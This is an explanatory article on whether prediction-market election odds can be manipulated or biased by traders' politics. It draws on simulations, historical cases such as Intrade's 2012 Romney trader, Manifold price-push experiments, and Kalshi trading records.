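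Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation produces a similar result with traders who disagree. They gave 11 traders 100 units each and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Once the price had settled at 50%, an outsider pushed it to 55%. The traders then adjusted their bets one at a time, in random order, knowing how far each order would move the price. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the price moved only about 40% of the way back to 50% and then stopped.

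The price distortion persisted because the outsider never sold. The other traders had to hold the opposite side of his bet, and cautious traders will do that only at a price that compensates them for the risk. Raising the number of traders from 11 to 61 made the price recover faster and more completely, since the traders correcting it had more combined wealth.

A deeper market makes a price harder to manipulate but also harder to correct. With ten times the reserves, moving the price five points costs the manipulator ten times as much, but the correctors also need ten times the wealth to undo the move. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a move of a given size would last longer in a very valuable market, partly because an expensive order looks more likely to come from an informed trader. Depth is still a serious obstacle for a manipulator with a fixed budget.

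Traders who correct a manipulated price in a prediction market have one advantage over people who bet against overpriced shares. They pay in full at the start, so nobody can demand more money from them if the manipulator pushes the price further. The contract also has an end date, after which it pays according to the election result, whatever other traders think, so a trader who can leave the money tied up until then does not have to sell at the manipulated price.

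In small markets, a manipulated price may go uncorrected because nobody is looking. A five-unit profit won't pay for an hour's research on a House district. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* reports that the median political trade on both Kalshi and Polymarket is only about 45 contracts. The typical bettor therefore can't correct much, and correction depends on marginal traders, the active, profit-seeking minority whose orders set the price.

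### Learning from a false price

So far the correctors have known that the price was wrong. In practice a trader who sees a candidate rise from 50% to 55% has to consider that the buyer may know something. Rasooly and Rozzi represent this with a learning rate λ, unrelated to Kyle's. A trader who originally put the chance at *π* now puts it at

λ × price + (1 − λ) × *π*

If a manipulator pushes the price from 50% to 55%, other traders may take the new price as evidence and move their beliefs a fraction λ of the way toward it. When λ is 0.4, someone who believed 50% now believes 52%, and expects 3 points of profit from betting against the push instead of 5. When λ is 1, every trader believes whatever the price implies, so nobody expects to profit from correcting it and the price does not recover.

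Traders have good reason to learn from prices that are usually right, so a market's good record can help a manipulator. Bayesian Investor argued that an experienced manipulator would push the price patiently instead of crashing it all at once. A gradual move looks much more like the arrival of news.

Traders have less reason to be swayed by a manipulated price if they already agree with one another or can check the price against a separate source. A presidential race has polls and published forecasts, but many House districts have neither. By this reasoning, a false price should last longest in the races where prices are already cheapest to move. Rasooly and Rozzi also tested their predictions by moving prices in 817 real markets, and again found that prices only partly recovered.

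### One rich bettor against a hundred others

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with one wealthy, biased bettor and 100 well-informed bettors who had different budgets and attitudes to risk. The contract's true value drifted at random, and at each of 100 time steps every well-informed bettor received a slightly inaccurate reading of it, revised their estimate and placed an order. The biased bettor always valued the contract at 60 cents, about 10 cents too high. The researchers varied this bettor's share of all the money in the market and ran each setting 100 times. The biased bettor needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error in the price.

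That threshold sounds reassuring, but it depends on how biased he is. Smart and colleagues show that, once the price settles,

error in the price = the rich bettor's share of the money × the error in his own estimate

A bettor with 40% of the money and a 10-point bias shifts the price by only 4 points. A bettor who treats victory as certain when the true chance is 50% is off by 50 points, so he could shift the price by 10 points with 20% of the money. Théo put Trump's chance at 80% to 90%. If the other traders averaged 50%, the formula implies that he needed about 29% of the market's money to cause a 10-point rise on his own, using the midpoint of his range.

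Under the formula, such an error lasts as long as the rich bettor keeps both his money and his opinion. Smart and colleagues also simulated how quickly a sudden shock wears off, using a rich bettor with 30% of the money and varying how far the others copied the market price. Slight or moderate copying barely slowed the recovery. When the others relied on the price alone, the error faded more slowly and the price swung up and down. Bettors who were reluctant to revise their estimates also delayed the recovery. The simulation's time steps don't correspond to days or weeks, so it can't show whether a false price would last through a month of news coverage.

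Copying does less damage here than learning does in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, probably because these bettors keep receiving new evidence. Rasooly and Rozzi's traders receive none after the price is manipulated, so nothing corrects a false belief. A real campaign falls between the two cases, since new polls keep arriving but may all share the same error.

In the simulation, well-informed bettors earned more when the biased bettor was present, which supports one step in Hanson and Oprea's argument. But the simulation fixed these bettors' number, starting budgets and quality of information, so it could not test whether the extra profit would attract new money or better research, as Hanson and Oprea expect. In October 2024, Théo's buying coincided with a flow of new money into Polymarket's Harris market.

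## What happened when people tried to move prices on purpose?

People have tried to manipulate election odds since the nineteenth century, and researchers have placed misleading bets to see how prices respond. Sudden price moves caused this way have usually faded within minutes or hours in busy markets, but most of a small move can last for weeks in quiet ones. One rich trader also seems to have held a busy market's price in place for hours on Election Day in 2012 by continuing to buy.

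### Party money in New York, 1880 to 1944

New York's election betting peaked in 1916, when bettors wagered the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and newspapers printed their names and stakes. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a fund for betting. Each side accused the other of rigging the odds. In 1916 Democrats claimed that money was flowing to Wall Street to make Woodrow Wilson look less likely to win and sway upstate farmers.

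Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, collected 3,701 daily odds from 52 races for president, governor and mayor, and found 46 allegations of manipulation in newspapers. Nineteen were about real bets placed to shift the odds. The other 27 were about wash bets between confederates, or bluffs, in which a bettor offered false odds and backed out when anyone accepted.

Rhode and Strumpf followed the Democrat's price from a week before each charge of manipulation to five days after it. In presidential races, an alleged Republican attack cut the price by about 2 cents, and it recovered the next day. After alleged Democratic attacks, the price jumped about 12 cents over two days, then fell sharply back towards its old range. Wash bets and bluffs made almost no difference. When they added state and city races, the price was still above its earlier range five days after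 an alleged Democratic attack, which they read as a sign that manipulation worked better in local contests.

Newspaper accusations are a poor marker of manipulation, though. Accusers needed a price move to point to, and some of those moves may have been responses to real news. The most successful manipulators, who moved a price slightly without being noticed, would not appear in the sample. There was also often little time to observe prices afterward, because half of the 19 alleged attacks came within about four days of the vote.

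### A racetrack and a Berlin party

In an early controlled test, published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer bet on racehorses chosen at random, then cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. Racetrack bets go into a common pool, and a horse's odds depend on its share of the money. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds seems to have vanished within around 20 minutes.

Cancelling a bet takes its money out of the pool, so most of its effect on the odds should disappear automatically. Camerer's test could still show whether other bettors had been fooled into following him, and apparently they had not, at least not for long.

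Before the 1999 Berlin state election, the local headquarters of the liberal Free Democrats e-mailed party members and urged them to buy the party's shares on a betting site. The newspaper *Tagesspiegel* was publishing the site's prices every day, and they put the party at 4.23%, just under the 5% of the vote needed to win seats. In the e-mail, which Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* reproduces, the party explained that many citizens took the market for "a result of opinion polls". *Manipulation in political stock markets* (Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel, 2004) documents the episode. It shows that the party wanted to move the price, but how far it succeeded is harder to say, since nobody knows what the price would have done without the e-mail.

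### Eleven trades in Iowa, and a raid in 2004

Rhode and Strumpf got around that problem in 2000 by having one of them manipulate the prices. The Iowa Electronic Markets listed two contracts on each presidential candidate. One paid out if the candidate won the most votes, and the other paid according to the candidate's share of the vote. Starting 110 days before the election, the researcher made 11 trades about ten days apart, totaling $3,116, or 2% of all the money traded. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. He traded in the evening, when few people were watching, to give each price change the best chance of lasting.

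Prices rose by an average of 4% in the first half hour. Half of that increase disappeared within two hours, and all of it within twelve. Trades in the winner contract alone had a larger effect, about 7%, which disappeared within five hours.

Pairing the contracts also showed whether other traders mistook the researcher's trades for news about the election. If they had, they should have repriced both contracts. But when the researcher traded in only one, the price of the other hardly moved.

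The test is good evidence about a presidential race with about a thousand active traders, plenty of polls and a second contract to compare against. But eleven trades are too few to rule out a small lasting effect, and the $500 cap on investments meant the test couldn't imitate a rich trader who keeps buying.

On October 15, 2004, an attack on the presidential market at TradeSports, an exchange based in Dublin, pushed George W. Bush's price from 54 to 10 within minutes. The exchange said that one investor was responsible. Rhode and Strumpf found from the trading records that the price returned to its normal range about three minutes after the selling stopped. An earlier attack on September 13 had lowered the price by 13 points, and that recovery took about 45 minutes. The October seller would have lost over 10% of the stake by buying back immediately. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the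 crash, which would have helped the seller if the aim was publicity.

### Paid manipulators in the laboratory

In a laboratory market, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave volunteers partial clues to the value of an asset and paid some of them extra for a high price. Those traders bid more, but the others compensated by changing the prices at which they would trade. The market was as accurate as it was without manipulators. In a follow-up by Oprea and colleagues (2008), manipulators also failed to mislead outside observers who had to forecast the asset's value from its price.

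Later experiments were less reassuring. Veiga and Vorsatz (2009) added a computer program that bought early in each round and sold later. When the asset was worth little, the final price was too high. Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) gave manipulators a lot of money and a strong reason to mislead forecasters, and found that they could wreck the market's usefulness. The optimistic and pessimistic results seem to differ largely because of how much money and determination the manipulators had.

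Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) found that people making decisions trusted informative prices too little when they knew that someone might be manipulating the prices, even if nobody was.

Rasooly and Rozzi object that these markets are very different from real ones. The traders are mostly students, the topics are abstract (such as the number of balls in an urn), and a study can rarely afford to run more than a handful of markets.

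### The Romney trader of 2012

Intrade, an Irish exchange, took more than $230 million in bets on the 2012 US presidential election. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) use the record of every transaction, which identifies accounts by number instead of name. One account, which they call Trader B, bought Mitt Romney contracts and sold Barack Obama contracts, and almost never did the reverse. Trader B put up about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over the campaign and a third in the last two weeks. It held nearly all its contracts to the end and lost $6.9 million.

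Most of the trading came from large standing orders that other people accepted. On the afternoon of Election Day, these orders included bids on Intrade for over 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71.

The wall of orders kept Obama's price on Intrade near 70 for hours despite heavy trading, while his price on Betfair climbed as news came in. Breaking through it at 7:30pm would have required over $100,000 already on deposit, because there was no quick way to send money to the exchange. Trader B spent more than $375,000 over the next 90 minutes to keep the price there. At about 9pm the orders disappeared, and Obama's price jumped to match Betfair's.

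Rothschild and Sethi consider three motives. One is that Trader B may have expected Romney to win. But for the last few months of the campaign, Obama's contract cost 5 to 10 points more on Betfair than on Intrade, so a bet on Romney was cheaper on Betfair. A trader who expected Romney to win and wanted to profit should have bet there, though Betfair was awkward for Americans to use and took bets in pounds.

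Trader B may instead have been hedging, meaning that the bet would offset losses on other investments if Romney won. A hedge works only if the prices of those investments move with the election odds. In 2004, share prices rose when a Republican victory looked more likely, but this pattern did not hold in 2012. When Obama's price dropped from 71 to about 65 around his poor first debate, stock futures slipped slightly. That also makes it unlikely that Trader B was pushing up Romney's odds to profit from shares. Rothschild and Sethi acknowledge that they checked only a broad index, so a bet on a particular industry remains possible.

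They think political manipulation is the most plausible explanation. Campaigns depend on looking viable, since donors, volunteers and perhaps voters abandon a candidate who seems to be losing, and Intrade was among the most watched indicators of the race. The timing also fits, since the wall came down almost exactly when voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls.

I think the case for manipulation is good but incomplete. About an hour after the wall of orders fell, Trader B came back and supported Romney at a lower price, which opened a new gap with Betfair. By then there were no swing-state voters left to encourage. Someone who stubbornly believed in Romney might do that, or someone trying to rescue a bad position.

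Like Trader B, Théo, who bet on Donald Trump in 2024, placed large, patient, one-sided orders and held his position to the end. But Trader B apparently ignored an obvious bargain on other exchanges for months, while Théo had no such bargain to ignore in October 2024, when Trump's price was similar on most exchanges.

Whatever the motive, the distortion was modest until the last hours, and Rothschild and Sethi doubt that it achieved any political purpose. Anyone could look up Betfair's odds, and users were posting screenshots of the strange order book that afternoon. A cruder push two weeks earlier had even less effect. On October 23, according to Free Systems, one large order raised Romney's price from just under 41 cents to nearly 49, but it soon fell back. Nobody has publicly identified the buyer. A burst of buying moves the price only until other traders respond, while a standing order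 can hold it in place until the money runs out.

### Nudging 817 markets at random

The largest test so far took place on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first group they bought Yes until each price rose 5 points, in the second they bought No until each price fell 5 points, and they left the third alone. They then recorded every price hourly for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

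The markets covered the 2024 presidential election, the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, artificial intelligence, sport and much else. Each had at least 10 traders, with an average of 27, and had been open for more than a week with at least 30 days left to run. Rasooly and Rozzi also skipped any market where pushing the price would cost more than 200 units of the site's currency. That was $2 at the rate for charitable donations, the main thing users could spend the currency on.

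Markets were randomly assigned to have their prices pushed up or down, so a lasting price gap between the two groups must come from the pushes or from luck. The gap started at 10 points.

| Time since the push | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days, all markets | 5.6 points | 44% |
| 60 days, unresolved markets only | 5.9 points | 41% |

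The last row is the fairest measure of the long-run effect, since a market that has already paid out sits near 0% or 100% regardless of any trade made two months earlier. But the estimate is imprecise. Allowing for sampling error, other traders could have undone between about a fifth and nearly two-thirds of the push. The one-week estimate is much more precise, with a plausible range of roughly 16% to 34%. By either estimate, most or much of a $2 push lasted longer than a news cycle.

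Upward pushes appear to have lasted better than downward ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. After a week, the raised markets were 4.4 points above the untouched group, and the lowered markets were 3.1 points below it.

Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted that some markets would resist better than others, and they split the sample to check.

| Feature of the market | Undone after a week, with the feature | Without it | p-value |
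|---|---|---|---|
| Higher trading volume in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Above-median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Above-median number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Above-median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

All five differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but only one has a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the feature made no difference. The researchers also didn't assign these features at random, so markets with more traders may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern continues in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, where other traders undid 37% of the push within a week.

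Recent activity seems to matter most because an automated market maker quotes the same price until somebody trades. If nobody visits for a week, a false price lasts a week, even if it fools no one. Much of the effect Rasooly and Rozzi measured is probably due to inattention. Their best evidence that some traders also learn from the false price is the comparison with Metaculus.

#### Would real money have helped?

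Manifold's users responded to incentives, although one could object that traders on a play-money site have little reason to correct mistakes. When the site announced that it would cut the charitable value of its currency by a factor of ten, the number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold in a week. The site's prices were also well calibrated before the experiment, with events priced at about 40% having happened about 40% of the time.

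Better evidence came in late 2024, when Manifold opened markets in a second currency that users could redeem for dollars, minus a 5% fee. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 110 of these markets, half up and half down on average, at a mean cost of $15.72 each. They used 4-point pushes this time because their paper was already circulating and traders might have recognized a series of 5-point jumps. Manifold closed the new markets on February 13, 2025, the day data collection was due to end, so the full sample covers six days.

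Prices in the raised group stayed above those in the lowered group on each of those days, and the gap narrowed as before. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, other traders undid 43% of the push, compared with 51% in the play-money version. With only 110 markets, this difference is not evidence that real money makes prices easier or harder to manipulate.

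#### Why the racetrack gave a different answer

Camerer's effect disappeared in minutes while Rasooly and Rozzi's lasted for months, but the two tests differed in several ways. Camerer withdrew his bets, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place, so other traders had to bet against them before the price could recover. Bettors on a race have to act within the hour, whereas a Manifold trader can ignore a market until next year. Races are also run every day, so regular bettors probably have a shared idea of what a horse's odds should be, while nobody has that kind of experience with a war or a one-off election.

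The contrast with Iowa in 2000 has a similar explanation. That experiment covered one famous race with polls and many active traders, so it was more like the Manifold markets that resisted manipulation best. The researchers concluded that political markets are hard to manipulate "beyond short time periods". That still looks right for a presidential race, unless someone like Trader B turns up, but not for typical small markets.

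Rasooly and Rozzi think their results, if anything, understate the problem. They made a single trade in each market, while a real manipulator could trade every few days and vary the amounts. They also suspect moderate price changes last longest, since tiny ones achieve little and huge ones look absurd. The TradeSports crash of 2004 fits this idea, since few people could believe that Bush's chances had fallen by 44 points in three minutes.

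### Nine seconds in Los Angeles

Kalshi reports a much more reassuring case. The company says a trader put more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality-television star, in the June 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles, and that this moved the odds for only nine seconds. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* attributes the nine-second figure to Kalshi's own study, and doesn't say how far the odds jumped or how many orders were involved.

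So the claim rests on Kalshi's word, and Kalshi has a strong commercial interest in it. The company earns fees from election trading and is CNN's official prediction-markets partner (Fortune, 2026). It also chose the example. One trade whose effect faded quickly is weak evidence of how often that happens, and the account doesn't show that the buyer wanted to mislead anyone.

The figure is still believable. By the morning after the primary, Kalshi's contract on who would become mayor had attracted about $51 million, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets See Bass-Pratt Runoff Taking Shape For Los Angeles Mayor*. In a market that busy, other traders can refill the order book almost at once. Nine seconds is too short for a person to find out whether the buyer knew something, so trading programs presumably did most of the refilling. Their speed measures liquidity more than anyone's judgement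 of the race.

A price can also be stable without being accurate, so the quick recovery is not evidence that Kalshi's odds were right. Just before the primary, Kalshi gave Pratt a 78% chance of reaching the runoff, but he finished third. That one upset doesn't prove the odds wrong, because events priced at 78% should fail to happen more than one time in five even when the odds are accurate.

### How many midterm markets are easy to move?

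Few political markets are as busy as the Los Angeles one. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 House and Senate races, on Kalshi, Polymarket and Polymarket US, as of August 10. Its press release says 87% had drawn either less than $10,000 or a larger sum from very few traders. Its full briefing says 87% had drawn less than $10,000, and 80% fell into either category. Those figures can't describe the same set of markets, because the combined share can't be smaller than one of its parts. The 80% may cover only Polymarket, the one exchange whose records show how many accounts traded. On any reading, at least four in five markets had drawn little money or few traders.

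According to the briefing, a $100 bet would have moved the price by 5 cents or more in 69% of the markets under $10,000 that had current orders. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices on Manifold by about the same amount. The numbers of traders were also similar. On Polymarket, 80% of the midterm markets had fewer than 100 wallets (accounts), and only 10 had reached 1,000.

Unlike Manifold, whose market maker moves its own quote, Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so after a small purchase the old bids are often still there to pull the price back. Professional traders also have more to gain from real money than from charity points. But a trader who corrects a $100 push makes only a few dollars, so I expect small pushes in such markets to last at least days, though nobody has run the experiment on them.

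The Collective's other headline figure, that 1% of Polymarket's wallets (about 400 of 39,820) made 68% of the midterm volume, is harder to interpret. The ten largest wallets made 17% of the volume. But volume measures trades, not holdings, so a program that buys and sells all day to earn the gap between bids and offers generates enormous volume with no stake in who wins, and it tends to steady the price. The ten largest wallets bet on 426 of the 470 seats, which looks more like that kind of trading than partisan betting. However, one person can own several wallets, as Théo did, so the true concentration may be higher. Spotting another Trader B would require knowing who holds the contracts on one side of a particular race, which can't be worked out from shares of total volume.

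Concentration had also fallen from 83% in 2024, and the August count came early in the season. At the same point in 2024, bettors had placed only 8% of the money they would eventually bet on congressional races. Some of the markets that $100 could move in August will have been much deeper by November. Many of the rest were on turnout, endorsements or the margin of victory. In 2026, 45% of the markets were on something other than who would win a race, up from 8% two years before. A false price on a candidate's exact margin does little harm if nobody quotes it. The most worrying odds are those on who will win an ordinary House seat, which may reflect the bets of only a few dozen people.

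## Do traders' political loyalties bias the odds?

Traders' political loyalties probably did not bias the odds much in the largest markets of 2024. Kalshi's traders were very different from the electorate, but most of their money came from Democratic areas while the odds favoured Donald Trump. The busiest traders' bets also had little to do with how their neighbours voted. However, this evidence covers one exchange for one month, and it would not reveal a bias that heavy traders of both parties shared. Loyalty clearly affects how casual traders bet, and that matters more in small markets.

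### Why people suspected a Republican lean

When markets rated Trump's chances 5 to 10 points higher than the polling models did, critics pointed to who was betting. An analysis on the financial news site Benzinga noted that twice as many men as women own cryptocurrency and that men favoured Trump. Polymarket's users pay in cryptocurrency, so they were in effect an unrepresentative sample of voters. The forecaster Nate Silver, then a paid adviser to Polymarket, wrote that its "crypto-adjacent user base has become more Trump-leaning". After the election, Better Markets made the same complaint about young men.

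The suspicion that traders' loyalties bias the odds was reasonable, since partisanship affects even professional forecasts. Crane and Strumpf cite research finding that Republican economists predict higher growth when a Republican is president, and that their growth forecasts are less accurate then. Amateurs betting on their own party's candidate could easily do worse.

But the complaint is valid only if traders buy the candidate they like, and data on their age and sex can't show whether they do.

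### Why a market is not a poll

A pollster asks people how they will vote, so a sample with too many young men gives a wrong answer unless the pollster corrects for it. Traders in a prediction market instead make money by working out how everyone else will vote. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien told Undark (2026) that it made little sense to be "comparing a forecasting device with a preference-registering device".

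Many bettors do back their favourites. In 1992, the economist Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed a reason prices might still be sound. They had studied the first Iowa market, whose prices were accurate even though only members of the University of Iowa could trade in it. Under their marginal-trader hypothesis, the average participant shows the usual biases, but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price.

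Suppose a candidate's true chance is 50%, and fans will spend $10,000 on Yes contracts at almost any price. One trader who knows the true chance can offer to sell them as many contracts as they want at 51 cents. The price stays at 51 cents, and the fans buy about 19,600 contracts, losing an average of one cent on each. In a poll, the fans would outnumber the trader and determine the result.

The trader has to put up about $9,600 to make $196 on average, so the hypothesis depends on neutral traders who have plenty of money and tolerate risk. The early evidence for the hypothesis came from Iowa markets that, according to Crane and Strumpf, had less than 0.01% of the volume of Kalshi's 2024 election markets.

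Critics of the 2024 odds also cited the idea, popularised by James Surowiecki in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), that crowds forecast well only if they are diverse. Surowiecki meant diversity of information and ways of thinking, so a thousand young men who each know a different county could forecast better than a thousand representative voters who have all read the same poll.

### How far can loyalty move a price?

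Crane and Strumpf turn the complaint into a formula. They treat the market price as the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each trader commits. The politics of the trader pool then distorts the price by roughly

selection gap × dependence of beliefs on politics

The selection gap is how far traders' politics differ from voters'. The dependence is how much traders' estimates of the outcome vary with their politics. Both are weighted by dollars.

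Suppose Republicans hold 60% of the money in a market instead of a politically balanced 50%. Republicans put their candidate's chance at 62% and Democrats put it at 50%. The price is 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 50, or 57.2 cents. With balanced money it would be 56 cents. The 1.2-cent distortion is the 10 extra points of Republican money multiplied by the 12-point difference in beliefs.

A distortion as large as the gap between the markets and the models in 2024 would require much more extreme numbers. Even if Republicans held 80% of the money, they would have to rate Trump's chances 33 points higher than Democrats did to raise his price by 10 points. A 5-point distortion would require a 17-point difference, which is easier to believe.

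The distortion is zero if either factor is zero. A market made up entirely of Republicans would have no distortion if its traders made the same forecasts as Democrats. But the formula measures how far the price is from what a balanced crowd would set, and a balanced crowd can also be wrong. In the example, if the candidate's true chance is 62%, the extra Republican money makes the price more accurate. The price is correct only when the errors in traders' beliefs, weighted by money, cancel out.

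Some fans will pay any price for their candidate's contracts without forecasting the result. In the formula, they are equivalent to traders who are certain their candidate will win. They lose money on average, so Crane and Strumpf expected loyalty to fade among frequent traders.

### Who bet on whom at Kalshi

Researchers tested critics' claims about traders using Kalshi's anonymous trading records for the month before the 2024 election. The critics were right about the demographics. Men made up 86% of traders and accounted for 97% of the volume, and just over half of traders were under 30, compared with a fifth of adult citizens.

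The records don't show traders' parties, so Crane and Strumpf used the 2024 vote in each trader's home zip code (postal area). The average American lived in a zip code that voted 49% Republican, compared with 45% for the average Kalshi trader. Weighting traders by volume lowered their figure to 28%. Traders who backed their neighbours' choice would have pushed the price towards Harris, yet 60% of the money went on Republican positions.

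They then grouped the traders by number of trades. To measure the influence of home politics, they counted someone from a zip code that voted 80 to 20 for Trump as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. The partisan gap in the table is the share of money that these "Republicans" put on Republican positions across all election markets, minus the share that "Democrats" put on those positions.

| Trades made | Share of traders | Share of all trading volume | Share of money spent buying the two presidential contracts | Part of that money on Trump | Partisan gap |
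|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.1% | 2% | 27% | 6.8 points |
| 2 to 10 | 57% | 1.9% | 20% | 56% | 6.9 points |
| 11 to 100 | 24% | 4.7% | 23% | 59% | 4.5 points |
| Over 100 | 5% | 93% | 55% | 65% | −0.2 points |

People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56 cents per dollar. They may have been betting out of political loyalty, or they may have preferred long odds, since Harris's contracts cost only about 40 cents. Bettors often overpay for underdogs, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found this bias in Kalshi's prices across more than 300,000 contracts. Wishful thinking among Democrats can't fully explain the single-trade bets, because even the "Republican" single-trade users put only 32% of their money on Republican positions.

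The partisan gap shrinks as people trade more and disappears among those with over 100 trades. These traders put about 64% of their money on Republican positions whether they lived in Democratic or Republican areas.

Because most zip codes are politically mixed, the method understates the gap between actual Republicans and Democrats. Crane and Strumpf therefore also compared zip codes that voted over 75% Republican with those that voted under 25%. The gap was 31 points for single-trade users and 37 points for those with 2 to 10 trades, so loyalty strongly affects casual bettors. Heavy traders still showed no significant gap.

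The male majority among traders did not tilt the market towards Trump either. Men voted for him by 55% to 43%, but among users who made only one trade, men put a smaller share of their money on Republicans (25%) than women did (36%). The gap was smaller among people with 2 to 10 trades, and men and women with more trades did not differ significantly.

### What the Kalshi evidence leaves open

Crane and Strumpf call their results the first direct confirmation of the marginal-trader hypothesis in a major election market. The records refute the simple version of the complaint, in which young men vote for Trump, bet on him and push up the price, but they are less convincing evidence of who set the price.

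Heavy traders' 93% share of volume exaggerates their influence, because volume counts every purchase and sale. Traders with over 100 trades supplied 55% of the $169 million spent on buying the two main presidential contracts. By that measure, casual bettors provided nearly half of the new money, so their loyalties could have affected the price. The effect is probably small and favours Harris. When Crane and Strumpf reweighted the trading so that each area counted in proportion to its population, the Republican share of the buying rose only from 58.5% to 60.2%.

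About four-fifths of heavy traders' money also came from people who bet on both sides. A market maker, who trades with all comers, holds whatever contracts other traders have just sold, so those positions would show no partisan gap even if the market maker were strongly partisan. Crane and Strumpf therefore separated the heavy traders who bet on both sides from those who bet on one. The two-sided traders showed no gap, while the one-sided traders showed a gap of 4.8 points, or 20 points in the most lopsided areas. Among people who pick a side, then, loyalty fades with experience but doesn't disappear.

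They argue that the two-sided traders' money sets the price and that these traders paid fair prices. On average, the contracts they bought cost 51.4 cents and paid out 50.7% of the time. This test is weak evidence of whether Trump's price was right. If someone buys equal numbers of Trump and Harris contracts, each pair costs about $1 and exactly half of the contracts pay out, whether Trump's true chance was 50% or 60%. The test does show that these traders avoided bad deals, as people trading for profit would.

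The effect of partisan money on the price depends on how market makers respond. If they have their own estimate of the race and sell to the partisans, they hold the price steady. If they raise their offers until the buying stops, the partisans set the price, even if the market makers are neutral. The Kalshi data can't distinguish these cases. Crane and Strumpf also accept that Kalshi's price may have followed other exchanges, such as Polymarket, whose traders they could not observe.

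Where traders live is also an imperfect guide to their politics. Traders with over 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users, or roughly 400 people, but they accounted for 79% of the volume. The finding that Kalshi's volume came from areas that voted 28% Republican therefore mostly reflects where a few hundred people live. A professional trader in Manhattan may not vote like their mostly Democratic neighbours. Crane and Strumpf checked the measure against PredictIt accounts with a known party registration and found that the local vote predicted registration well. This supports the method for ordinary users, but the check doesn't cover the largest traders, because PredictIt's betting limit kept them away.

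The test's biggest weakness is that it can't detect a bias shared by heavy traders of all parties. If people who trade thousands of times a month liked risk, followed the same commentators and thought Trump was unstoppable, they would bet on him at the same rate in Brooklyn and rural Texas, and the partisan gap would be zero. The results would look the same if the traders had good information. Trump's victory doesn't show which explanation is right, for the same reasons that applied to the French trader's bets.

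Kalshi provided the records and has an interest in the results, but the study reports several findings unfavorable to the exchange, including the persistent loyalty of heavy traders who bet on one side and the poor performance of Kalshi's House odds.

### PredictIt in 2016 and New York in 1900

PredictIt's records show the registered party of some of its traders, so Crane and Strumpf could observe loyalty more directly. In 2016, 962 people traded its head-to-head market between Trump and Hillary Clinton, including 178 registered Democrats and 61 registered Republicans. Republicans placed 58% of their contracts on Trump, compared with 36% for Democrats.

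They attribute this 22-point gap to PredictIt's $850 limit, which stops profit-minded traders from staking enough to outweigh partisan traders. Schmitz and Rothschild (2019) similarly found that high fees and a ban on automatic trading left PredictIt to small retail investors. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with Kalshi is weaker than it looks because party registration is a more precise measure of loyalty than the vote in someone's zip code. In lopsided areas, where the zip code is a good guide to loyalty, Kalshi's casual traders showed gaps of 31 and 37 points, both larger than PredictIt's.

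Three-quarters of the contracts in that PredictIt market belonged to traders with no recorded party or a minor-party code, and these traders leaned towards Trump about as much as Republicans did. Known Clinton donors also bet on Trump more than other traders did. Crane and Strumpf interpret these bets as insurance, since a Clinton supporter who bets on Trump gets some money if he wins. If so, political preferences can push a price in the opposite direction from the one critics expect.

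New York's election bettors were unrepresentative in a different way. Crane and Strumpf found census records for 80 bettors named in newspaper reports on the 1900 election. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Their median age was 41, while Kalshi's typical trader in 2024 was in his twenties. Even so, New York's odds were well calibrated over the following decades.

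This shows that a narrow group of bettors can produce good odds, but not how. Newspapers named prominent bettors, who may not have resembled the rest, and the sample doesn't record each bettor's political leanings. William McKinley also won the 1900 election easily, so the result was not hard to predict.

### Do a few skilled traders set Polymarket's prices?

Polymarket's traders are harder to describe because its public records don't identify them. Crane estimates that Americans supplied about 30% of its volume in the year to April 2026, with a plausible range of 19% to 48%. Most of the money therefore probably comes from people who can't vote in US elections, although they can still have strong opinions about those elections.

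The Jerusalem Post describes a study by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues that looked for the marginal traders among 1.72 million accounts, with $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. To separate skill from luck, they compared each trader's profits with 10,000 simulations in which the outcomes were random. Skilled traders and market makers made up less than 3.5% of accounts, but their orders predicted both the next price movement and the final result. Prices were closer to the eventual outcome when these traders did more of the trading. Another 67% of accounts lost money, and their losses largely funded the others' profits.

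The study also tested whether skill lasts. Of the accounts that looked skilled in one set of events, 44% still looked skilled in a separate set, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. But only 12% of the biggest winners did better than luck could explain, so someone who has made a fortune on Polymarket is more likely to have been lucky than well informed.

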